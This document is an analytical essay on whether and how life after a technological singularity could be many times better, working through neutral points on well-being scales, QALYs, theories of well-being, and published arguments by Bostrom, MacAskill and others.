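# How much better life after a technological singularity could be, and how to put a number on it

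## The claim that life could be ten or a hundred times better

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines overtake people at research and invention. These machines would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could speed up the development of the next, and technology might advance further in a few years than it had in the centuries before. Most writers now describe the singularity in terms of its main cause, superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Whether and when this will happen is a separate dispute.

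Post-singularity life means life after people have built superintelligent AI, the result has gone well for them, and technology is near the limits of physics. A superintelligence might also kill everyone, but that risk affects the odds of reaching such a life, not how good it would be. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to build such a system, describes some of the more modest improvements people hope for, including cures for all diseases, regrown neurons for Alzheimer's patients, and therapies that restore youthful vigour to old bodies. He also mentions mind uploading, which would move a person's mind onto a computer, though his argument does not depend on it.

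Some writers go on to put a factor on the improvement. To state the claim exactly, take well-being to be how good a life is for the person who lives it. The quality multiplier, k, is then

k = (well-being in one year of post-singularity life) ÷ (well-being in one year of present life).

Here k is the well-being in a year of life after the singularity divided by the well-being in a year of life now. If k is 10, one year then has as much well-being as ten years now. This ratio is meaningful only if there is a neutral point, a level at which a stretch of life is neither good nor bad for the person, and philosophers disagree about where that point lies.

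The multiple, k, also depends on whose present life is the baseline. Suppose, in invented units, that a year is worth 2 to someone poor and ill and 8 to someone healthy and comfortable, and that both would reach 40 after a singularity. Then k is 20 for the first person and 5 for the second. Bostrom relies on this difference when he writes that people whose lives go badly now could rationally accept more risk for a chance at the new world. A claim that life could be "ten times better" therefore needs to specify which person's life, or what average, it starts from.

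It is also ambiguous whether the better lives would be human. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings able to live extraordinarily good lives. The older philosophical term is "utility monster", which the paper drops as pejorative. A world full of digital super-beneficiaries could have a huge average level of well-being while people got little of it. People might even end up with less, because the newcomers could have stronger moral claims to scarce resources. The value of the world would increase greatly, but we could not infer k for a human being from that increase.

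### Quality, length and number

Two other improvements often travel with k: longer lives and more people. The total value of a future, relative to the present, is roughly a product:

value = quality × length × number.

The length factor is the easiest to estimate. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. He then supposes that rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007), which is 35 times as long. If each of those years were also ten times as good, the life ahead of a person would be worth 10 × 35 = 350 times what it is worth now. If ten times as many people lived such lives, the total would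 be 3,500 times as large, but no individual would be any better off. Bostrom leaves out the number of people because he takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist.

So a large figure for "how much better" may reflect very little improvement in the quality of life. The split between length and quality also matters to anyone who values distant years less than near ones. Economists call this pure time preference and model it with a discount rate, which Bostrom sets at 3 per cent a year in his middle case. The table applies his mortality figures to one person, whose remaining life under present conditions counts as 1. It includes his pessimistic case, in which medicine adds only 20 years.

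| Years of life expected after the singularity | k | Value with no discounting | Value discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 15 | 11.8 |
| 1,400 | 2 | 70 | 3.6 |
| 1,400 | 10 | 350 | 17.9 |

With discounting, extending life from 60 years to 1,400 raises its value by only about half, while raising k from 2 to 10 still multiplies it by five. For a person who discounts at this rate, the value depends almost entirely on k, the factor with the least evidence behind it.

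Simple multiplication also assumes that the thousandth year is worth as much to a person as the thirtieth. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would take a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore tries raising the quality-weighted total to the power 0.74, following a curve from health economics on which each extra year adds less than the one before. Without discounting, this reduces the 350 to about 76.

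An uploaded mind running ten times as fast would live ten subjective years in one calendar year. An optimist could count this as ten times the quality (k = 10) or ten times the length, but using both would count the same gain twice. Counting it as length seems cleaner, since no moment of the life has become any better.

### What "ten times" means on three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. They would read the same k quite differently.

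Hedonism is the view that well-being consists of pleasure minus suffering, where pleasure includes contentment and joy as well as bodily pleasure. On this view, a year that is ten times better has ten times the net pleasure. Because a year has a fixed number of hours, the increase has to come from less pain, more good hours, or more intense ones. Suppose a day has 16 waking hours, with four pleasant hours at +3 each, two unpleasant ones at −2, and ten that are neither. The total is 8. If medicine removes the unpleasant hours, the total rises to 12, or 1.5 times as much. If every waking hour becomes as good as today's pleasant ones, it rises to 48, or six times as much. For a tenfold increase, the hours must average +5, which is better than a good hour now. For a hundredfold increase, they must average +50, nearly 17 times the pleasure of a good hour now. These numbers are arbitrary, but the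 pattern is general. Fixing what is wrong with a life and filling it with its own best moments can raise k only so far, and any further increase has to come from feelings more intense than the person has now.

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, with stronger desires counting for more. If someone today has 60 per cent of what they want, weighted by strength, giving them the rest makes their life only about 1.7 times as good. A tenfold gain requires creating new or stronger desires and fulfilling them, and it isn't obvious that this helps anyone. In a well-known example, a person is offered a drug that causes a fierce craving every morning, along with a free lifetime supply. The drug would create thousands of strong desires and satisfy all of them, but most people would still decline it. A defender of the theory can answer that a craving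 is a poor model for, say, a new love of music, which people are usually glad to have acquired. That is probably right, but the defender then needs a rule for which new desires count, and k will depend on that rule.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and the appreciation of beauty. A person could know ten times as much, at least by some crude count. It is harder to say what ten times as much friendship would be, since forty friends are not clearly better than four. A list theory also needs a rule for combining its items. If well-being is the sum of three items that start at the same level, they must rise tenfold on average to give k = 10. If it is their product, so that knowledge is worth more to someone with friends to share it with, each needs to rise only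 about 2.15-fold. A list theorist who claims k = 10 is therefore assuming some such rule, even if they don't state it.

The theories can also give the same future different scores. Centuries of intense, solitary bliss might score very high under hedonism but low under any objective-list theory that includes friendship.

### The QALY

Health economics has a unit for the quality of a year, the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. It is a year of life weighted by its quality, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Researchers can estimate the weights by asking people how much time they would give up for better health. Bostrom cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. To those patients,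 a year in their current health was worth at least eleven-twelfths of a year in excellent health, so the multiplier k for excellent health was at most about 1.09.

The patients were very old and in hospital, so the figure is surprisingly low. But it covers only health, and nobody asked the patients about anything beyond the best health they could imagine.

The QALY scale stops at 1, so perfect health would improve the life of a person whose present weight is 0.8 by a factor of only 1.25. Bostrom states his results in QALYs without defining the term, and gives present life a weight of 1 and life after a successful launch a weight of 2 or 10. He still multiplies weight by years, but he doesn't use the procedure that gives QALY weights their meaning. That is legitimate in a model, but a weight of 10 has none of the evidence that supports a weight of 0.7, because no health survey could produce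 a 10.

### Who has given a number

Explicit figures are rare and serve different purposes. Bostrom uses his as inputs, running most of his models of launch timing with k = 2, which he labels a small quality difference, and one comparison table with k = 10, which he labels a large one. He argues that the life to be gained would plausibly be "of immensely higher quality" than the present one, and he points to health, abundance and the end of ageing, but he does not derive 2 or 10 from any of this. By contrast, a reader can check his 1,400 years against a life table. He mentions lives 1,000 or 10,000 times better only to note that such values would change his results little compared with more modest ones.

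An unsigned forecasting sheet, in which people divide their probability among seven kinds of future, uses a figure of 100. Its second-best category, "Weak Utopia", covers futures equivalent to filling the universe with lives "more than 100x as good as current human lives". The category below it, "Pretty Good", runs from 1 to 100 times as good. The figure is the boundary between these two categories, not a prediction that life will be that good, and the sheet includes no reason for choosing it.

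Almost the same boxes appear, with words in place of the multiples, in the essay by Soares (2022), *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. Soares credits the main divisions to Rob Bensinger, who asked him to sort outcomes into them:

- Strong Utopia realises at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value.
- Weak Utopia loses more than that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid, merely human civilisations, in which people come closer to their potential and far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
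- Pretty Good falls short of that, but at least matches a universe of lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person of about 2022.
- Conscious Meh is worse again, though no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience. Unconscious Meh is the same with little or none.
- Weak Dystopia is worse than an empty universe, and Strong Dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

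If the sheet and the essay place the border of Weak Utopia at the same point, then a well-run civilisation of ordinary human minds would already have lives a hundred times as good as ours. Neither document defends this bold claim. Perhaps nobody intended it, and the 100 was just a round number for "a great deal". The numbers Soares attaches to the boxes are probabilities, which he presents as rough and off the cuff. He also guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude worse". That ratio compares whole futures, counting every star and every mind, so it mixes the quality of lives with their number and cannot serve as a value of k.

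*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* also compares whole futures. One option is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", a future with, among other things, minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings. The other is a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. If the centuries before extinction count for little, the gamble has the higher expected value only when the best case is more than ten times as good as the common-sense utopia. The essay grants that intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia but argues that the intuition is mistaken, partly because people can live inside a moral catastrophe while enjoying great abundance. Its example is the present, with tens of billions of animals factory-farmed each year. This is at least an argument for a large ratio, but the baseline is a world much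 better than the present one, and the ratio again compares whole futures rather than a year of one person's life.

Other writers on very good futures give no ratio. They describe how much better life could be through images, such as a sleeper waking up or an ocean beside a drop of water. These images fit a life three times better about as well as one 3,000 times better.

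## What "ten times better" requires: a zero point and a unit

To call one life ten times better than another, and not just better, we need a scale with a fixed zero. Temperature is an easy way to see why.

Someone without a thermometer can still sort days into cold, mild and hot. This ordinal scale gives the order of the days but not the distances between them, so the numbers 1, 2 and 50 would label them as well as 1, 2 and 3. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences. A rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of only 1.36. The ratio changes because the zero on both scales was chosen for convenience. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, the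 lowest possible temperature. The two temperatures are about 293 and 283 kelvin, so the warmer one is only 3.5 per cent hotter. Changing the unit would multiply both numbers by the same amount and leave the ratio unchanged.

Claims about well-being also require different scales. "Life after the singularity would be better" requires only a ranking. "The gain would be four times as large as the gain from curing my back pain" requires equal steps. "Ten times better" requires both equal steps and a zero, which is the neutral point. A life can be worse than neutral, so the neutral point, unlike absolute zero, is not a minimum.

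### One improvement, many values of k

Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and that the steps are equal. Present life is a 6 and post-singularity life is a 10. If N is the neutral point, then

k = (10 − N) ÷ (6 − N).

With N at 0, k is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7. With N at 5, k is 5 ÷ 1, or 5. With N at 5.9, k is 4.1 ÷ 0.1, or 41. With N at 6, k is undefined because the formula divides by zero. With N above 6, the present life is worse than neutral and k is negative (−3 when N is 7), so it has no meaning as a number of times better.

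The two lives are the same in every case, and the gain is always four points. The formula can also take this form:

k = 1 + (gain ÷ how far present life is above neutral).

So k can be large because the gain is large or because present life is barely above neutral. If N is 5 and someone's life improves from 5.1 to 6, it becomes ten times better but only reaches the level of ordinary present life in the example. Someone who goes from 9 to a perfect 10 gets a k of only 1.25. A claim that life could become 40 times better may therefore depend more on the speaker's low opinion of life now than on how good they expect the future to be.

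Averaging makes this worse. Suppose three people are at 5.1, 6 and 8, N is still 5, and all of them rise to 10. Their individual multiples are 50, 5 and 1.7, and the average is about 19. But if we average their well-being first and then divide, the multiple is 3.7. The person at 5.1 accounts for most of the difference. A person at 4 has no meaningful k, but can still be included in the average well-being.

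The gain of four points doesn't depend on N. Someone choosing between two ways of living could use the gain and ignore k, unless one option carried a risk of death. They would then need to know how much their present life is worth compared with no life.

### Where people put the neutral point

Researchers have tried to find the neutral point by asking people. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates for the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and improve well-being. All eight are on a scale from 0 to 10, some after conversion. The last column of the table below applies each estimate to the move from 6 to 10.

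| What people had to judge | Who answered | Neutral point | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point on a ladder at which life is worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75 people in the UK | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 | 2.1 |
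| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35 people, probably in the UK | 2.49 | 2.1 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 | 2.2 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 | 6.7 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 | none |

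The mean of the eight is 2.82, which would make k about 2.3. But the mean combines answers to different questions. Most questions about death or a life worth living give low figures, while the question about satisfaction gives a figure near the middle of the scale. The 6.05 is harder to interpret, but perhaps people can find a year unacceptable without thinking they would be better off dead. Wording matters even within one project. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot study, *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, people put the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.3, and the point at which they were indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3.

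It isn't clear which of these figures k should use. Someone at 2 may want to stay alive for their children's sake, because they expect things to improve, or because they fear dying. None of these reasons makes the present year good for them, which favours a figure near 5. But Dupret and Plant point out that many people around the world rate their lives below 5, and a neutral point of 5 implies that extending those lives would be bad. With a neutral point of 0, even a life of constant agony could never count as bad, because nobody can give an answer below 0. A number in between avoids both extremes, but no theory supports a particular one.

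Dupret and Plant suggest that the right zero may depend on what well-being is. For a hedonist, the zero would be the point on a happiness scale where someone is neither happy nor unhappy, presumably 5. If well-being is a person's overall judgement of their own life, people may be entitled to set their own neutral points, and k would then have a different zero for each person. The two views may be compatible, because people at 2 on a satisfaction scale might expect their happiness and unhappiness to balance out.

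The zero point also changes the value of the lives people already have. Dupret and Plant measure this value in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is a gain of one point on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Thirty more years at 7 are worth 60 WELLBYs if the zero point is 5, but 150 if it is 2. If that person could reach 10 after a singularity, lowering the zero point from 5 to 2 would reduce their k from 2.5 to 1.6. A lower zero point therefore makes present life more valuable and the improved life a smaller multiple of it. Anyone who uses a high zero point to get a large k should use the same one to calculate what people would lose by dying.

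None of the estimates is solid. Most samples are small, several of the surveys are unpublished, and some mix different ideas of well-being in one scale. Dupret and Plant also warn that respondents may not have understood such a complex question.

### Are the steps equal?

So far we have assumed that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. Economists have long doubted that feelings can be measured like this. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes how economists effectively gave up on measuring or comparing feelings and began using "utility" to refer to preferences instead. Interest in measuring happiness revived in the 1970s, and so did the doubts. The best-known recent statement of them is Bond and Lang's *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019).

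Their objection is that happiness scales are only ordinal. Suppose a survey offers three answers: not too happy, pretty happy and very happy. In one town everyone is pretty happy. In another, half the people are very happy and half are not too happy. If we score the answers 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. If we score them 1, 2 and 10, the divided town averages 5.5 and the other averages 2. If we score them 1, 9 and 10, the divided town still averages 5.5, but the other averages 9. All three sets of scores keep the answers in order, and nothing in the survey favors one set over the others.

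Bond and Lang argue that real data nearly always allow such a reversal. With large samples, the estimated distributions of happiness in two groups almost always cross, and some way of stretching the scale then reverses the ranking of their averages. Bond also told Purdue University (2019) that people who choose the same broad category may differ in how happy they are, and that these studies can't measure the difference. When Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known results, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, none held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

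One reply is that a reversal may be possible but implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, argue that a reversal would require people to use the scale very unevenly, whereas the evidence suggests that they use it in roughly equal steps. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables. Other researchers have proposed comparing medians, since stretching the scale can't change which group's median is higher. Another proposal is to time the answers. People tend to answer faster when their feeling is far from the border between two categories, so response times contain some information about differences within a category.

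The largest test so far is Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026). They first ran experiments on how people use response scales, and found that people treat the steps as nearly, but not exactly, equal. They then reproduced 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 25 per cent of the results changed sign under some plausible stretching of the scale, and about 60 per cent did when any stretching that kept the order was allowed. This is fairly reassuring about the direction of an effect, such as whether unemployment makes people less happy. But relative sizes, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, changed substantially even when the stretching was plausible.

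Unfortunately, k is a relative size, so it is sensitive to uneven steps on the scale. If the neutral point is 5 and every step has a size of 1, k is 5. If the four steps from 6 to 10 instead grow to 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, k is 7.5. If they shrink to 0.85, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4, k is 3.5. Both versions are close to equal steps, scoring below 0.1 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of unevenness, which runs from 0 (all steps equal) to 1 (the whole range of the scale lies in a single step). Yet k is more than twice as large in the first version as in the second, even though the zero and both survey answers stay the same.

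Even if the steps were perfectly equal, we would have only an interval scale, and we would still need to find the neutral point.

### Why a QALY weight stops at 1

The QALY already has a zero (a state as bad as being dead) and a unit (a year in full health). It also has a ceiling of 1 per year, because of how researchers set the weights. In a time trade-off, they might ask someone how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain illness, and divide the answer by ten. A year with an illness is no better than a year in full health, so the answer should be at most ten years and the weight at most 1. This ceiling suited health economists, who wanted to compare treatments, because the best a treatment can do is restore full health.

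A weight of 10 therefore changes the meaning of the scale. Bostrom gives present life a weight of 1, so his unit is a year of life as it is now, whether the person is well or ill. In using a weight of 10, he assumes that life could become far better than health alone could make it. If we interpret the 10 as a health economist would, a person with ten ordinary years left should be indifferent between living them and living one wonderful year before dying. Someone who preferred the ten years might doubt that any year could be so good. They might also value the extra nine years for reasons unrelated to quality, in which case multiplying years by weights would misrepresent what they want.

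Putting these weights on the life-satisfaction scale shows how large they are. UK Treasury guidance on valuing well-being cites a neutral point of 2, from the study of trade-offs in the table above. A present life rated 6 is then four points above neutral, and a life twice as good is eight points above neutral, a rating of 10. So Bostrom's "small" multiplier of 2 puts our imaginary person at the top of the scale. For k to be 10, the new life would have to be 40 points above neutral, a rating of 42. If the neutral point were 5, the present life would be only one point above neutral, and the new life would need a rating of 15.

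Both ratings are above 10, the top of the scale. Such a life could still be possible, since people give their ratings with present lives in mind and a 10 may not be the best life there could be. But we can't learn from the surveys what a 15 or a 42 would be like.

### A fraction of the best possible future

Another option is to measure down from the best future people could reach, instead of up from the present. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025; summarised in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*) gives human extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by someone much better informed than we are. Another future has a value of 0.3, for example, if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per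 cent chance of extinction. A future above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one above 0.9 is a "eutopia".

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that judgements about gambles don't supply a zero or a unit, so they choose two outcomes and assign numbers to them, much as you would set a thermometer's scale using the freezing and boiling points of water. They also set aside moral views on which some futures can't be compared.

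They argue that most futures would get a low score, including many that people would be delighted to live in. In their simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. If there are five factors and each is at one half, the product is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 per cent of the possible value. If value were the average of the factors instead, the same future would have 50 per cent.

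A single low factor can make the product low even when all the others are high. In one of their examples, the six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. They compare this to a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. Such a life may be closer in well-being to a typical life than to the best lives.

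They also draw each of the five factors at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average value of a future is then about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, while one in a thousand reaches 0.48.

The multiplication is easier to accept for some goods than for others. Diversity, for example, probably matters less in a world where everyone is miserable. The paper's stronger point is that a rich and contented society could get many important questions wrong without noticing. It might create too few people, or too many. It might mistreat digital minds, or give them so many votes that they displaced human values. It might fill space with machines that feel bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom, in which case almost all value would be lost unless hedonism is true. People who were never born can't object and blissful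 machines would have no reason to, so the inhabitants of such a world might have no complaints.

### Much better than today, and still far from the best

A world could therefore be many times better than ours and still have only a small fraction of the possible value. MacAskill (2025) writes in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the paper, that the difference between today's world and a common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the difference between that utopia and the best feasible futures. Suppose that continuing present human life for as long as the utopia would last had a value of 0.000001, and the utopia had a value of 0.0001. The utopia would be 100 times better but would still lack 99.99 per cent of the possible value. If the values were 0.008 and 0.8, the utopia would again be 100 times better, but it would be a mostly great future. Neither the multiple nor the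 fraction can be calculated from the other alone.

The figures of 0.0001 and 0.8 for the utopia are Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations for two kinds of moral view. The low figure is for a view on which value keeps growing with the resources people put to good use. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The high figure is for views on which value has a ceiling. MacAskill has since argued for a view of this general kind. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* calls it "saturationism" and describes it as the view that welfare stops adding value once enough similar lives exist.

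None of this gives us a large k. Empty distant galaxies don't make a person in the common-sense utopia worse off. When a future scores low because it is small, the missing value would have belonged to other people. For a low score to suggest that an individual's life could be much better, the missing factors must be ones that would improve that life, such as deeper friendships or more intense happiness.

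### Objections to the fraction

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as ones where humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe or gives digital beings no moral consideration. The scale includes negative values, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future a value of −1 on some views and −10,000 on another. But factors between 0 and 1 can't multiply to a negative number. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive number.

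The number of factors is also arbitrary. The post notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have something like 10⁻²⁰ of the best one's value, though 67 factors at one half would be enough. The post takes such a small fraction as a sign that MacAskill has understated his case for improving the future, but it could equally be a sign that the model is too sensitive to how we count factors. If we split the treatment of digital minds into their legal rights and their living conditions, with each at one half, the five factors become six and the score drops from 3 to 1.6 per cent, though we have only described the same future in more detail.

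In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, one reader argues that extreme fragility weakens the case for trying to fix things. If dozens of factors are going wrong, correcting one might make the future ten times better, raising it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best, and still leave almost all of the possible value missing. The reply is that this may hold for 100 factors but not for five, and that people could also act to improve all the factors together. If the five random factors always rose and fell together, the average value would be about 17 per cent, instead of the 3 per cent expected if they were independent. Full independence seems unlikely, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get some of the other questions right too.

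Other comments question the two fixed points. One reader asks whether the 99.99th percentile is close to the best. If most of the possible value lies in the top one in ten thousand futures, the scale continues far above 1, and a "eutopia" could be a small fraction of what is possible. Another says extinction is too vague to be a zero. A violent, painful extinction tomorrow would be worse than a painless one, and an extinction after a million pleasant years would be much better than either. The authors agree that they should at least have written "near-term extinction", and that an exact zero would need a very specific outcome.

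This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the scale for ratios. If the present is again at 0.000001 and the utopia at 0.0001, the utopia is 100 times as good as the present. If we then move the zero to a slightly worse extinction, one that had a value of −0.0001, the present becomes 0.000101 and the utopia 0.0002, so the utopia is only about twice as good.

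## What could make life so much better, and what might be lost

Writers who expect life to become far better point to four sources of gain, each with its own argument: an end to harms such as disease and poverty; more hours like the best ones people already have; greater capacities for thought, feeling and relationships; and kinds of experience that no human has had. The promised gains get larger down this list, and the evidence for them gets weaker.

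### Removing harms

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes what powerful AI could do in its first five to ten years if everything goes right. He expects biology and medicine to advance as much in that time as they otherwise would in 50 to 100 years, which would defeat most diseases and cure or prevent most mental illness. He is less sure that AI would end poverty, and notes that annual output per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. He doesn't estimate how many times better life would be.

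The 0 to 10 scale gives rough values of k. With the neutral point at 2, someone who goes from 3 to 7 when their depression ends has a k of 5. Someone who goes from 6 to 7 when a treatment ends their back pain has a k of 1.25.

Physical illness may also reduce well-being less than healthy people suppose. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, points out that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, while most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which life satisfaction rose slightly from people's twenties to their eighties. Healthy people may therefore overestimate how much curing an illness would improve life.

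Mental illness, by contrast, directly affects how a person's hours feel. Amodei writes that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of conditions such as addiction, depression and schizophrenia, and that billions have milder troubles. For the worst off, k could be very large. Some of them may now be below the neutral point, which would make k meaningless for them even though their gain would be among the largest of all.

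The last harm to consider is drudgery. In the invented day from earlier, removing the unpleasant hours raised the total from 8 to 12. If five of the ten neutral hours are spent on commuting and chores, and machines take these over, the total stays at 12 until the person finds something better to do. If all five become pleasant, at +3 each, the total rises to 27, and k is about 3.4. So removing harms might make a comfortable person's life between 1.1 and 3.5 times as good, and a badly off person's life five times as good or more.

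### The argument from history

Comfortable people may find even this hard to believe. Jason Crawford takes up their doubt in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book that he has published in instalments through Roots of Progress. Maybe life could be 10 per cent better, the doubter thinks, but ten times? Crawford's answer is an argument from history:

1. Most people in 1800 were extremely poor by modern standards, yet they felt they were doing fine.
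2. They felt this way because people judge what is "enough" by what they grew up with.
3. We judge our own lives in the same way.
4. So our feeling that little is left to improve is poor evidence that little is.

This seems right, but it only removes a reason for thinking that k is small. To support the claim that k is ten, Crawford would need to show that life is already many times better than it was in 1800, and that another gain of the same size is possible.

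Evidence in one of Crawford's own footnotes makes the first of these harder to show. Nobody surveyed happiness in 1800, but researchers have estimated it from the emotional tone of millions of digitised books, and he reports that their estimates are fairly stable over time. He adds that reported well-being doesn't closely follow income per head over the longest periods with data.

If well-being is how people feel about their lives, this suggests that two centuries of extraordinary progress produced a k close to 1. People born after a singularity might also grow up thinking they were doing fine, and feel no better than we do. On an objective-list theory, the gain since 1800 could be large, because people now have knowledge, choices and surviving children that they may take for granted, but we can't use the evidence on happiness to measure that gain.

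An optimist could also object that the tone of the books reflects the small part of the population that wrote them, and that a farm labourer who had buried two children may not have felt fine at all. This doubt is reasonable, but it leaves the gain since 1800 unmeasured, so the optimist can't use that gain as evidence for a tenfold one in the future.

### Making the best hours common

Bostrom (2008), in *Letter from Utopia*, starts from something that readers can check against their own memories. The letter comes from the reader's possible future self, who asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in prayer, or in a conversation on a terrace at night. Such a moment can prompt the thought "Why can't it be like this always?" An hour later, the "soot" of ordinary life has covered it. Bostrom gives no figures, but an argument with numbers might go like this:

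1. The best 1 per cent of a person's waking hours, about 58 hours a year, are each worth 20 ordinary hours.
2. Technology could make every waking hour that good.
3. The value of a year is the sum of the value of its hours.
4. So a year could be 20 times as good as it is now.

The arithmetic needs a small correction, because present life already includes the best hours. If the best 1 per cent of hours are worth 20 each and the rest are worth 1, the average hour now is worth 1.19, and k is 20 ÷ 1.19, or about 17. If a tenth of all hours are bad, worth −2 each instead of 1, the average falls to 0.89 and k rises to about 22.

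Unlike most arguments about the far future, this one relies on states that human brains have already produced, so we know they are possible. But the value of 20 is invented, and we could only improve on it with evidence about how intense experiences are. Memories are doubtful evidence. Bostrom writes that we forget how good life can be at its best, but people may also exaggerate how good a day was when they describe it later.

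We also don't know whether every hour could be like this. The letter says that people "are not built for lasting bliss", and in the posthuman essay Bostrom suggests that present humans may be able to sustain only so much happiness without mania or some other disorder. Going further would mean changing the brain. He thinks differently built minds might feel far more pleasure and still respond sensibly to their surroundings. This is possible, but no one has built such a mind.

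Simply adding up hours causes more trouble, because many of the best hours depend on the ones before them. Winning a championship with old friends is wonderful partly because of the training and the friendship, so an extra hour of winning can't simply replace an hour of training. If each of the best hours needs ten ordinary hours first, the average is (20 + 10) ÷ 11, or about 2.7, and k is only 2.3. A drug that produced the feeling of victory on demand would keep k at 17 for a hedonist, but many other people would think it left out most of what made the victory good.

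### Greater capacities

Bostrom's posthuman essay defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what anyone today could reach without new technology. He names three: staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humour), and feeling. Crawford's hopes start more modestly, with raising the average person to the 99th percentile in intelligence, memory, energy, mood and many other traits. If six such traits were unrelated, only one person in a trillion would now reach that level in all of them. But rarity doesn't measure well-being, and on a hedonist view the improvement in mood might matter more than all the others combined.

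For a larger k, people often compare us with other apes. Bostrom once imagined the great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas among the advantages. They would have been right about the bananas and would have missed everything else. As an argument:

1. A good human life is many times better than a good ape life.
2. The main reason is that people can think, feel and relate to each other in ways that apes can't.
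3. Technology could extend human capacities by as much again.
4. So a life with those capacities could be many times better than a good human life.

No one has measured how many times better our lives are than a chimpanzee's, and the answer depends heavily on the theory of well-being. A chimpanzee with enough food, good company and time to play may enjoy its days about as much as an office worker does, so a hedonist could put the multiple near 1, or even below it. On an objective-list theory that includes science and art, the multiple is enormous, but mainly because the chimpanzee has almost none of either, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. Comparing a posthuman with us would not inflate the multiple in the same way, since we already have some science and art.

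It might also be a mistake to rank good lives of different kinds. A thriving rhododendron isn't better off than a thriving clover, so a thriving posthuman may not be better off than a thriving human. Bostrom replies that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense. People care about things, and would care about other things if they knew of them, so a person can have a real interest in understanding or feeling more. This is a good reply for someone who wants to hear more in music than they now can, but it helps less with the comparison between apes and humans, because a contented chimpanzee doesn't want to hear music the way humans do.

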